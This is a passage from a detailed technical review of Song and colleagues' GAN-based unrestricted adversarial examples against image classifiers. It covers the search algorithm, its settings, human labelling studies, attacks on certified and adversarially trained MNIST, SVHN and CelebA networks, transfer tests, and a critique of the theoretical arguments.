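$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

One term in the search's loss rises when the auxiliary classifier, c, becomes less sure that the image shows the source class. Song and colleagues include it because they hypothesize that c and the classifier under attack, f, make mostly unrelated mistakes. If so, c will usually still label an image that fools f correctly, so it can stand in for a human judge during the search. Their transfer tests give this some support, since most of the images that fooled one MNIST classifier did not fool others.

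The auxiliary classifier c is a weak substitute for human judgment, though. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN* that an image can get the right label from c without looking realistic to people, so the attack still needs a label check after the search ends.

### A worked example

Suppose the code has three coordinates, with ε = 0.1, λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 0, and the attacked classifier initially gives the target class 1% confidence. The target-class term is then 4.6. The hinge is 0 because the code has not moved yet, so the total is also 4.6.

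After some steps, the three coordinates differ from their starting values by 0.05, 0.3 and 0, and the classifier's confidence in the target class is 60%. Only the coordinate that moved by 0.3 is outside the free range, by 0.2. The weighted hinge is

$$50 \times \frac{0 + 0.2 + 0}{3} = 3.33$$

The target-class term has fallen to 0.51, so the total is 3.84, down from 4.6 before the move. If the same coordinate had needed to move by 0.4 to reach 60% confidence, the hinge term would have been 5.0 and the total 5.51, which is worse than not moving. Reaching 60% confidence lowers the total only if the coordinate moves by less than about 0.35.

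Adding the auxiliary term with a weight of 100 changes the result. Suppose the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the source class falls from 100% to 97% after the move. That drop adds 3.05 and brings the total to 6.89, so the search would turn back. With this weight, even if the move itself added no penalty, raising confidence in the target class from 1% to 60% would not offset a drop in the auxiliary classifier's confidence to below about 96%.

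The hinge averages over all the numbers in the code, and real codes have many more than three. In a code of 128 numbers, the length Zhao and colleagues used for photographs, one coordinate that is 0.2 outside its free range adds a penalty of only 0.08, compared with 3.33 in a three-number code. So the hinge hardly restricts any single coordinate, but it does restrict the code as a whole. Going from 1% to 60% confidence lowers the classification loss by 4.1, which offsets an average excess of about 0.08 per coordinate when λ₁ is 50. If the movement is spread evenly, each number ends up less than 0.2 standard deviations from its start, much the same as in Zhao and colleagues' searches against LeNet. A search that starts from one-in-a-million confidence can lower the classification loss further, offsetting about three times as much excess.

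### The algorithm

For a targeted attack without added noise, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a random code z⁰ from the normal distribution and set z equal to it.
2. Generate an image from z and the source class, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, going back through the attacked classifier and then the generator.
4. Change z by α times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. The number α is the step size.
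5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps have passed.
6. Generate the final image and query the classifier. If the label with the highest confidence is the target class, return the image. Otherwise, discard it and go back to step 1 with a new random code.

The pseudocode that Song and colleagues printed in their appendix contains two slips, which would defeat the attack if a programmer copied them.

The hinge appears there as max(|z_i − z_i| − ε, 0), which subtracts each coordinate from itself. It is always 0, so it would not keep the code near its starting value. The correct version subtracts the starting value z_i⁰, as in the paper's main text and on the conference poster by Song and colleagues.

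The other mistake is in the last assignment, after the classifier has given the target class. It copies the empty variable x_attack into x instead of copying the successful image x into x_attack. The loop runs for as long as x_attack is empty, so the program as printed would discard every adversarial image it found and never stop.

#### What the restarts hide

Because of the restarts, the classifier labels every image the algorithm returns as the target class. People may not see the source class in these images, though, and the success rates that Song and colleagues report measure only how often they do.

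In most work on small perturbations, the success rate is the share of given images that the attacker gets the classifier to misclassify, so a classifier that resists nine attempts in ten looks robust. Under the restart rule, the same resistance would make the attacker compute about ten times as long, but the reported rate could stay the same because it doesn't count discarded starting codes. The rule also favours starting codes that make the classifier easy to fool, so the returned images are not a random sample of the generator's 7s.

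This search runs for all T steps, even if the label changes at step 20, and keeps raising the confidence in the target class as long as the hinge term rewards it. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' search, it doesn't look for the nearest code that changes the label, so its latent distance doesn't estimate the smallest change that would fool the classifier. The final check has no confidence threshold, so with ten classes, the target class can rank first with well under half of the total confidence.

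#### Cost

Searching with gradients takes much less computation than random sampling. The targeted MNIST attack needs 500 gradient computations, one per step, if its first attempt succeeds, whereas Zhao and colleagues' faster algorithm needs something like 200,000 queries per image. A gradient computation takes more work than a query, but not hundreds of times more.

The search is still slow compared with perturbation attacks. Wang and colleagues found that it took at least 2.5 minutes to make 1,000 MNIST images on a single graphics card. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps the result within the pixel limit, took 1.8 seconds. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a few thousand test images, but it matters a great deal for adversarial training, which has to make new attack images throughout the classifier's training.

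### Untargeted attacks

For an untargeted attack, Song and colleagues replace the target-class term with

$$-\max_{y \neq y_{\text{source}}} \log f(y \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

At each step, this term depends on the wrong class with the highest confidence. Suppose the classifier gives a generated 7 a confidence of 90% for 7, 6% for 2 and 3% for 1. The term is then 2.8, and the step raises the confidence in 2. If 1 later overtakes 2, the steps raise the confidence in 1 instead, so the attacker doesn't have to guess in advance which wrong class is easiest to reach. The final check also changes to accept any label except the source class.

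The attacks on certified defences use the untargeted version of the search, because a certificate guarantees that no small perturbation changes the correct label to any other, which is a claim about untargeted attacks. When there are only two classes, as with the female and male faces, there is only one wrong label, so the targeted and untargeted versions are the same.

### The settings

Song and colleagues attacked three MNIST classifiers. One, by Madry and colleagues, had undergone adversarial training, meaning it learned from perturbed images. The other two, by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Kolter and Wong, had certified defences. For SVHN and CelebA, Song and colleagues adversarially trained their own classifiers. They published the following settings, where "noise" is the limit on the added pixel noise described below.

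| Attack | λ₁ (hinge) | λ₂ (auxiliary) | ε (free range) | Noise | Step size α | Steps T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry, targeted | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | none or 0.3 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST, Raghunathan, untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | none | 10 | 100 |
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong, untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | none | 1 | 100 |
| SVHN, targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | none | 0.1 | 200 |
| SVHN, targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 300 |
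| CelebA, female to male | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | none or 0.03 | 1 | 200 |
| CelebA, male to female | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | none or 0.03 | 0.1 | 200 |

The auxiliary weight λ₂ is 0 in every MNIST attack, so the auxiliary classifier only helps to train the generator. During the search, only the class input and the hinge keep a 7 looking like a 7, and neither depends on the generated image. If the generator produces a bad 7 from a code near the starting point and the target classifier labels it a 2, the loss still decreases.

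Later descriptions of the method tend to miss this difference between datasets. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the attack as a search for images that fool the attacked classifier but that the auxiliary classifier still labels correctly. That description fits the SVHN and CelebA attacks but not the MNIST ones. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* is more accurate because it links the dependence on an auxiliary classifier to the larger datasets.

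The term was probably left out for MNIST because the generator draws the requested digit reliably enough without it. House numbers and faces are harder to generate, and for them a weight of 100 makes the auxiliary term very strict, as the worked example shows.

The free range also varies a great deal. An ε of 0.1 lets each number in the code move by a tenth of a standard deviation without penalty, while 0.001 allows almost no movement before the hinge applies. For CelebA, the free range is a hundred times wider for turning male faces into "female" errors than for the reverse, and the step size differs by a factor of ten. The researchers seem to have tuned these settings by hand for each attack. An attacker with full access to the classifier could do the same, but anyone applying the method to a new kind of picture shouldn't expect one set of numbers to work.

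Some of the step sizes are hard to reconcile with the printed update rule. If the latent code has 128 numbers, a coordinate that leaves its free range in the attack on Madry's network is pushed back by about 0.4 at the next step, four times the free range. In the attack on Raghunathan's classifier, the push is about 7.8, which would move the coordinate far outside the values the generator saw in training, and the following step would move it back. The printed rule may omit something the researchers' program does, such as smoothing the steps, or the classifier's gradients may be so small that few coordinates ever leave the range. The program is public, so anyone repeating the experiments can work from it instead of the pseudocode.

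### Adding pixel noise

A generator can't produce every legitimate image, and some of the images it misses may be ones that would fool the classifier. Song and colleagues widen its range by adding a small amount of noise, which they adjust along with the code:

$$g(z, \tau, y) = g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

Here τ has one number for each pixel value in the image. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than ε_attack, and the search needs no penalty to keep the noise small. Both the attacked classifier and the auxiliary classifier receive the noisy image.

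The algorithm draws τ at random from a normal distribution at the start of each attempt, so half of the pixels already have noise above 59% of the maximum before the search begins. At every step, the algorithm divides the gradient for τ by its length, so that the whole vector τ always moves the same distance α. Song and colleagues say they found this effective but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that tanh flattens out as its output nears −1 or 1, which would shrink the ordinary gradient and slow the search.

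They argue that the noise does not change what people see, provided that ε_attack is small. This is reasonable for SVHN and CelebA, where the limit of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. They had trained the attacked classifiers on perturbations of up to 16 levels, so this noise alone was within the range those classifiers were trained on. On MNIST, the limit is 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. A person could probably still read the digit but would notice the speckling, so the noisy version loses some of the realism that was the reason for searching a GAN.

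### Perturbation attacks as a special case

The noisy version becomes an ordinary perturbation attack when Song and colleagues replace the neural network generator with a lookup table. The code z is then a whole number, and g(z, y) returns the z-th test image of class y. For example, if the source class is 7, code 2 gives the second 7 in the test set.

They then let the hinge weight λ₁ grow without limit and set λ₂ to 0. Moving from one test image to another changes the code by at least 1, and the penalty for that is now unlimited, so the code stays at its random start and only the noise can change. The remaining problem is to take a random test image of a 7 and find a change of at most ε_attack per pixel that makes the classifier output the target class. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent solve almost the same problem by different steps.

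They make a similar claim about Zhao and colleagues' method, that it is a special case of their framework, given a suitable generative model. The claim holds for the problem, since both methods search near a starting point for a code whose image fools the classifier, but not for the algorithm, because theirs uses gradients and a class input and Zhao and colleagues' uses neither.

The search is "unrestricted" in that it doesn't compare an image's pixels with those of an existing image, but it does limit how far the code moves from a random start. Wang and colleagues include this limit in their version of the definition and describe the method as still constrained by the input noise. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but it misstates the definition.

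### What the attacker needs

The search needs white-box access, so it can't attack a random forest or a commercial service that returns only labels. But some of the images also fool other classifiers trained on the same data, so an outsider could attack their own classifier and hope that the images also fool the target.

The attacker also needs many images and, unlike Zhao and colleagues, needs labels for them, because the generator has to learn what each class looks like.

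Song and colleagues trained the generators on all the images in each collection but the classifiers only on the training images. For MNIST, the generator had 70,000 images and the classifier 60,000. For CelebA, the numbers were 202,599 and 150,000. The gap is widest for SVHN, which has a large set of extra images, so the generator had 630,420 images and the classifier 73,257.

A real attacker could plausibly collect that many pictures of house numbers or faces. But the generators also trained on the test images used to measure the classifiers' accuracy. Madry's network has an accuracy of 98.4% on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, so it mislabels about 160 of them, and the generator trained on all 10,000. If the generator closely reproduced some of those 160 digits, the search could find errors that an ordinary test had already found. There is no evidence that this happened often, and 160 is a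 small share of the 70,000 images the generator trained on, but using only the training set would have ruled it out. On SVHN, the attacker's advantage may come partly from the additional data, which a defender could have used to train a better classifier.

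## Did people still see the intended class when the classifier erred?

Workers who labelled the images from the gradient search recognised the intended class in 84% to 92% of them, depending on the kind of picture and the classifier. The share was much lower for the digit 1. Workers could also often tell which images were artificial.

*Generative Adversarial Examples* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of their paper under a different title, reports that they hired the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They chose digits and faces because workers find these less ambiguous than, say, CIFAR-10 photographs.

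### The label check

Each worker saw ten images at a time. Each image had a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or did not belong to any class. Five workers labelled each image, and Song and colleagues took the majority answer as the correct label. They first tried the procedure on real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority answers matched the known labels. So carelessness rarely explains why a majority reads a generated digit as something other than the intended class.

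An image counts as a success if the majority of workers choose the source class. For example, one generated 0 looked like a 0 to the workers and a 7 to the classifier, so it was a success. Another image meant to be a 0 did not look like one to the workers, so it was a failure regardless of the classifier's prediction.

Because the search restarts until an image fools the classifier, every image the workers saw had already fooled it. A "success rate" of 85% therefore means that 85% of the returned images are real classifier errors. In the other 15%, the generator produced a different class or nothing recognisable.

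The workers disagreed a fair amount, which the majority vote hides. All five gave the same label to only about half of the images (around 55% for the faces). There is no matching figure for real images, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary labeling mistakes. But the success rates would be much lower under the rule in the contest that Brown and colleagues announced, which requires every judge to agree. At most about 55% of the faces would then count.

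The label check is still a clear improvement on Zhao and colleagues' pilot study, which never asked participants which digit they saw. It is a weaker test of realism, because a worker who sees an odd but readable 4 will probably click "4" rather than "N/A". The success rate therefore mostly measures whether people can recognise the class.

### Attacks on certified defences

Song and colleagues first attacked the two MNIST networks with certified defences. Kolter and Wong's network is certified for 94.2% of the test digits at an L∞ limit of 0.1, so no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can succeed on more than 5.8% of them. For Raghunathan's network, the maximum success rate is 35.0%.

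For each network, they generated 1,000 untargeted images of each digit, without added noise. The table gives the percentage of images in which workers saw the intended digit.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
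| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The 1s are the exception. For Raghunathan's network, workers saw a 1 in fewer than half of the images that were supposed to show one. The 1s are a tenth of the images but account for nearly four in ten of the failures against each network. Without them, workers would have seen the intended class in 90.8% and 92.3% of the images for the two networks.

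A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it without making it unrecognizable. Once the search has bent or thickened the stroke enough to change the classifier's answer, people may no longer see a 1 either. Nothing in the search prevented this, because the loss for the MNIST attacks did not include the auxiliary classifier. The 7s, which also have few strokes, have the second-lowest rate for both networks.

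These rates compare well with simple filtering. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports a test that used an ordinary GAN to generate digits, without any search, and kept those that Kolter and Wong's network labelled differently from the requested class. Mechanical Turk workers saw the requested digit in only 66% of the digits kept. In the rest, the generator had made the mistake. Song and colleagues used a different GAN and labelling procedure, so the gap between 66% and 88.8% isn't an exact measure of what the search adds.

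#### Did the attacks break the defences?

One of the three reviewers who assessed Song and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, called the results against the defences somewhat misleading. The defences were meant to protect against small perturbations, which this attack doesn't use, so the reviewer wanted Song and colleagues to acknowledge more explicitly that the test was not a fair evaluation of the defences.

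Song and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper that their results do not mean the original defence is broken. The attack does not invalidate Kolter and Wong's certificates, because they cover only small changes to existing digits.

The 88.8% is the share of returned images that workers labelled as the intended class, while the 5.8% is a limit on the share of test digits an attacker can alter successfully. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the attack is fifteen times as effective as the certificate allows. The experiment does count against the hope that a network proven to be stable around test digits would also be reliable on other legible digits.

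### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Certified training took too much computation for larger datasets at the time, so Song and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on all three kinds of picture. In these targeted attacks, they generated 100 images for each pair of source and target classes and had workers label them.

The first two columns of numbers describe the networks. "Pixel attack" is the share of images on which projected gradient descent fooled the network when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets. The last two columns give the share of latent-search images in which workers saw the source class.

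| Dataset | Accuracy on test images | Pixel attack | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Madry's network) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The MNIST and SVHN rates are each based on about 9,000 images, covering 90 pairs of digits. The faces have only two pairs, female to male and male to female, which would make 200 images. But no whole number out of 200 gives 91.1%, so the number of faces must have been different.

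Song and colleagues warn that the pixel-attack column is only a reference, because those attacks were untargeted, which is easier, but limited to small changes, which is harder. The column does show how robust each network was to begin with. Madry's network was very robust, since the best published attack fooled it only 10.4% of the time. But a standard 20-step pixel attack already fooled the SVHN network on six images in ten, so the 84.2% for SVHN is weaker evidence that latent search can get around a good defence.

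Adding noise had no consistent effect. It raised the SVHN rate by 7.4 points, lowered the CelebA rate by 4.4 points and left the MNIST rate almost unchanged. In principle, noise could help because it helps fool the classifier, so the latent code has to move less and the image stays closer to a typical member of its class. But the SVHN attack with noise also used a larger step size and more steps, so the noise may not have caused the gain.

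#### Training on the generated images

The same reviewer asked why Song and colleagues had attacked only networks trained on small perturbations. The reviewer thought it would have been more natural to train a network on the generated adversarial images and see whether the attack still worked.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, researchers ran Song and colleagues' published program with its original settings for untargeted attacks, and trained a network of Madry's design on the results for 300 steps of 64 images each. The attack quickly stopped working. They explain that the generator never changes, so the search can only return images from the space it covers. Once the classifier has learned to label that space correctly, there is little left to find.

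That helps a defender who has the attacker's generator, but it helps others less. The same researchers built a rival attack that retrains the generator against the classifier. They trained a classifier on 80,000 of the generator's images, retrained the generator, and repeated this more than 30 times. Each time, the retrained generator produced new images, over 80% of which fooled the classifier. The answer to the reviewer's suggestion is therefore mixed, because training on generated images stops an attack that uses a fixed generator, but an attack that uses a different generator can still succeed.

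### Could people tell the images were artificial?

A certificate covers pixel changes only up to a limit, so an attacker could also fool a certified network with larger ones. Song and colleagues argue that people would notice such changes, and they ran a second test with workers to check.

They attacked both certified networks with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and raised the limit on pixel changes until the attack succeeded about as often as the latent search. The limit was 0.31 for Raghunathan's network, where the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time, and 0.2 for Kolter and Wong's, where it succeeded 83.5% of the time. They then paired each adversarial image with a random real MNIST digit and asked workers to point out the synthetic one. A worker who couldn't see a difference would be right about half the time.

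| Network attacked | Workers spotted the pixel attack | Workers spotted the latent search |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Workers spotted the latent-search images less often than the pixel-attack images, but still far more often than by chance. If workers guessed at random whenever they saw no difference, they saw one in about 54% of the latent-search pairs for Raghunathan's network, against 86% for the pixel attack. For Kolter and Wong's network, the figures are 56% and 75%. The latent images were therefore less conspicuous than heavy pixel noise, but these results don't show that people took them for real handwriting.

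The two attacks were also matched on different quantities. The pixel attack's 86.0% is the share of digits that fooled the network, while the latent search's 86.6% is the share of images that people labelled as intended, among images that all fooled the network. Similar percentages don't make the attacks equally strong, so the choice of 0.31 and 0.2 as the limits for comparison is somewhat arbitrary.

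#### The plain background

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Song and colleagues thought that the result was due to the choice of MNIST, whose digits sit on a plain background where any speckle is easy to see. The reviewer thought that the images from the pixel attack just looked like MNIST digits with a fuzzy background, and that noticing the fuzz doesn't mean the digit itself looks less like handwriting. The same distortion might be hard to see on a richer picture, so the reviewer suggested using CIFAR. The reviewer also thought that the latent-search images looked tampered with, or at least clearly distorted.

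Song and colleagues expect the difference to reverse over time, because better defences force pixel attacks to make larger changes and better generators produce more convincing images. They think latent-search images may eventually be much harder for people to spot than pixel-attack images in every case. But this is a forecast, and they ran the comparison only on MNIST.

The reviewer has the stronger case here. On the SVHN network, a pixel change of 0.03, about a tenth of the change that workers spotted on MNIST, was enough to fool the classifier on 59.9% of the images. Few people would see a change that small in a photograph of a house number. A GAN's small mistakes in a photograph might well be easier to see, but nobody compared the two.

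#### Is it the generator or the search?

Workers may have spotted the latent-search digits because the search had distorted them, or because the GAN's digits never looked quite real. The test did not include ordinary digits from the same GAN for comparison, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

Later studies did include such images. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack on generated pictures of rooms, outdoor scenes and objects. The pictures came from StyleGAN, a more advanced generator. Mechanical Turk workers, asked whether each picture was real or generated, called 74.7% of the ordinary StyleGAN pictures real. They said the same of 74.3% of the adversarial pictures from one version of the attack, which changes fine detail, and 70.8% of those from another, which makes coarser changes. In a separate label check with three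 workers per image, the majority saw the correct class in 99.2% of 4,800 adversarial pictures.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports much the same for MNIST, using a harder test. Workers looked at ten digits, nine of them real, and picked the one they thought was generated. A perfect generated digit would go unnoticed 90% of the time. Images from a generator retrained to fool Kolter and Wong's network went unnoticed 50% of the time. Misclassified images from the same generator before this retraining went unnoticed 53% of the time, so most of what gave the images away was there before the attack.

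In a repeat of the side-by-side test on MNIST, workers took the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues' latent search against the same network. Neither method fooled people reliably, since a rate of 50% would mean that workers couldn't tell the generated digits from the real ones.

### Do the images fool other classifiers?

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier has to rely on images made against a different one.

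Song and colleagues took the images they had made to fool Madry's MNIST network, kept those in which workers saw the intended digit, and tested five other classifiers on them. Two were ResNets, a kind of deep convolutional network, one trained normally and the other adversarially. The third had the same design as Madry's network but was trained normally. The last two were the certified networks. The table shows how often each classifier was correct.

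| Classifier | Real test digits | Latent search | Latent search with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

By construction, Madry's network misclassified all of these images. Without noise, the three uncertified classifiers labelled more than nine in ten correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. Even a network with the same design but different training labelled 95.1% of the images correctly.

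The introduction to the early draft highlights a different number, a 35.2% reduction in the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's certified classifier. This is a drop of 35.2 percentage points, from 98.2% to 63.0%, and it was measured on images with added noise. Without noise, the drop is 13.9 points. The noise changes pixels by up to 0.3, three times the limit that the network's certificates cover, so much of the damage may come from an ordinary large perturbation that the search added to a generated digit.

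The results for the two ResNets are similar. Adversarial training made little difference on the images without noise (93.7% against 92.7%) but helped much more on the noisy ones (84.9% against 73.8%), as expected if training on pixel changes protects against little else. Noise helped the images transfer to every network except Raghunathan's, which did slightly better on the noisy images.

The first column is also an imperfect baseline, because it gives accuracy on real digits while the other columns use generated ones. A classifier may do worse on a GAN's digits even if nobody has searched for errors, and this could account for part of each drop. A test on ordinary images from the same GAN would have shown how much.

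*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* tested more pairs of networks with its own attack. The researchers made about 20,000 images against each of six MNIST classifiers and tried them on the other five. The share that also fooled the second classifier ranged from 1.3% to 67.8%. One certified network mislabelled about half or more of the images made for each of the others, while the remaining networks were usually much harder to fool. The researchers concluded that transfer may depend more on the networks than on the attack. They don't seem to have removed images in which people saw a digit other than the intended one. Such images would fool almost every classifier, so the true transfer rates are probably somewhat lower.

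### How reliable are the human studies?

Any attack without a limit on pixel changes depends on people to confirm that it worked, so the quality of the human studies matters. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, complained that few papers on such attacks test their images on people and that none of those tests gives statistically significant results. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) repeated this criticism in a fuller paper, *SCOOTER*, and applied it to the study by Song and colleagues, among others. They say that such studies typically leave out one or more details readers need to trust or repeat them, such as who took part, what they were paid, how many people the study needed, and whether they were paying attention.

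The criticism is fair for the side-by-side test but overstated for the label check. The label check on the certified networks used 10,000 images per network, so the sampling error on the overall rate of 86.6% is below one percentage point. The trial on real digits also shows that the majority votes were accurate. The side-by-side test had no comparable trial, and its sampling error is unknown because Song and colleagues report percentages without the number of judgments. If the judgments were independent, about 40 per attack would be enough to make the difference between 76.8% and 92.9% statistically significant, and about 120 would be enough for the smaller difference between 78.2% and 87.6%. Song and colleagues may well have collected that many.

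Inattention is a problem in online studies. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports rejecting about 10% of submitted work because it failed a check of whether workers had read the instructions, and paying workers a bonus for each generated image they spotted. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and could use the answers of 346 after testing for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. Inattentive workers would push the results of a side-by-side test towards 50% and make artificial images seem more convincing than they are.

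#### A stricter test

In Fazlija and colleagues' procedure, each participant rates 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial ones on a five-point scale, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The images pass if the two groups' average ratings differ by no more than 0.2. The researchers check this with an equivalence test, which assumes that the groups differ by more than 0.2 unless the data rule it out. A standard significance test would be inadequate because failing to find a difference may only mean that the study was too small.

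They applied it to six newer attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. Three of these change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. All six failed, and the best averaged a rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs shown alongside, a gap more than five times the permitted size. The papers that introduced these attacks had generally claimed people would not notice the changes.

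None of the six attacks makes an image from scratch. Fazlija and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, since they define an unrestricted adversarial example as requiring an original image that the classifier labels correctly and a modified version that it gets wrong. An image generated from a random code has no original, so their results don't apply directly to the images of Song and colleagues. Their rating procedure could still be used on those images, because it compares the average ratings of two groups and participants need not see an image and its original. On MNIST, the outcome isn't hard to guess, because workers had already picked out more than three quarters of the generated digits.

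A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also looked for cheaper substitutes. The attack that people found most obvious scored best on Fréchet distance, a common automatic measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, did better and would cost about $5 per attack. It gave negative ratings to most of the images from five of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from the sixth, which people also found hardest to spot.

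## Why does the search find errors, and whose errors are they?

When the generator is asked for a 7 and the classifier gives the image another label, the classifier may have mislabeled a good 7, or the generator may have produced something else. Workers saw the requested class in 84% to 92% of Song and colleagues' images, so most of the errors were the classifier's. Song and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for why such errors should happen. Other researchers explain them as ordinary test mistakes, or as a result of differences between generated and real images.

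### Small steps that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why small perturbations fool classifiers by assuming that a classifier's score is almost linear in the pixels, s(x) ≈ wᵀx + b. Under that assumption, the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε so that all the changes push the score the same way. If the weights have magnitudes of about 1, the score of an image with n pixels moves by about εn. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and an ε of 0.1, that is about 78.

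Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the latent code. They take a classifier with two classes and assume that the score of a generated image is almost linear in the code:

$$s(g(z, y)) \approx w_g^\top z + b_g$$

Moving each of the m coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about εm. They argue that this can be enough to change the label because m is large. For a code of 128 numbers and an ε of 0.1, the change is 12.8. With random signs, the effects of a step of the same length would mostly cancel out, changing the score by only about ε√m, or 1.1. A gradient search can therefore find errors that someone drawing random codes would rarely see.

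The estimate εm holds only if the weights have a typical size of about 1, and whether a change of 12.8 is enough to cross the boundary depends on how far away the score started. Song and colleagues don't measure the size of the weights or that distance, and they don't test how close the score is to a linear function of the code.

They also assume that the generator produces a legitimate image of the requested class from every code, and that the classifier correctly labels the image from every starting code. Taken literally, the second assumption rules out the conclusion, because the shifted code is itself a possible starting code and the classifier would have to label its image correctly too. The sensible reading is that the classifier is right on almost all randomly drawn codes.

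The assumption that the generator never errs is harder to relax. If it holds, every disagreement between the two networks is the classifier's mistake by definition. The linear argument can therefore explain why the label changes, but not which network is wrong.

### Is the generator harder to push off its class?

Song and colleagues discuss imperfect generators in an appendix. They argue that a generator is harder to disturb than a classifier because it turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. So when a small step in the code produces a disagreement, they consider the classifier more likely to be at fault.

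They support this with a proposition about linear maps. Let W be a random matrix that turns m inputs into n outputs, with independent entries no larger than K in size. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|W \Delta x\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon K m \left(1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \frac{1}{m}\log \frac{1}{\delta}}{n}}\right)$$

The left side is the largest average change per output that an attacker can cause by moving each input by at most ε. On the right, the factor εKm grows with the number of inputs, and the square root shrinks as the number of outputs grows. The table shows the bound for MNIST-sized networks, with ε = 0.1, K = 1 and δ = 0.01.

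| | Inputs | Outputs | Proposition's bound | εKm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 128 | 784 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Classifier | 784 | 10 | 161 | 78.4 |

The last column shows a serious weakness. Each output is a sum of m products, none larger than εK, so no output can move by more than εKm, whatever the matrix. The proposition multiplies this limit by a number greater than 1, so its bound is always looser than the limit itself, which holds with certainty and doesn't need independent entries. The multiplier is also the only part of the bound that depends on the number of outputs. Without it, the comparison shows only that the generator has fewer inputs.

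The idea behind the proposition is still sound. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 at random. With 128 inputs and one output, an attacker can move the output by 128ε by changing each input by ε in the direction that suits it. With 784 outputs, the directions that suit one output are close to random for the others, so the average output moves only about a tenth as far. If generators were random matrices, it would be hard to change all their pixels by much at once.

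But a trained generator is far from random. Its Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. The entries of this matrix are not independent, because thickening a stroke darkens dozens of neighbouring pixels together. Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong and say they haven't rigorously proved the extension to non-linear networks.

Their inference has two further problems. First, it compares upper bounds, and limits of 12.8 and 78.4 are compatible with a generator that moves by 12 and a classifier that moves by 2. Second, the largest weight K may differ between the two networks.

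The other is that the average change per pixel is a poor measure of whether the class has changed. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 turns it into a 9. If that takes changing five pixels from black to white, the average change over the image is 0.006. Sliding the whole 4 two pixels to the left changes the image much more and leaves it a 4. The network sizes are also the same for every digit, so the proposition can't explain why workers recognised so few of the 1s.

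A small step in a network's internal space can also produce a large change in the image. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, used a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier that can run backwards, so each internal representation corresponds to exactly one image. When they attacked the pixels with projected gradient descent, the image moved by an L2 distance of 1.5 and the representation by 23.9. When they attacked the representation directly, one of their methods moved it by only 0.06, yet the image changed by 9.6. Some of the images looked very different from the originals. Unlike a GAN, this network was not trained to produce good images from nearby codes, so a GAN probably behaves better, but whether a short step in its code keeps the class still has to be checked.

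### Ordinary test errors, found by searching

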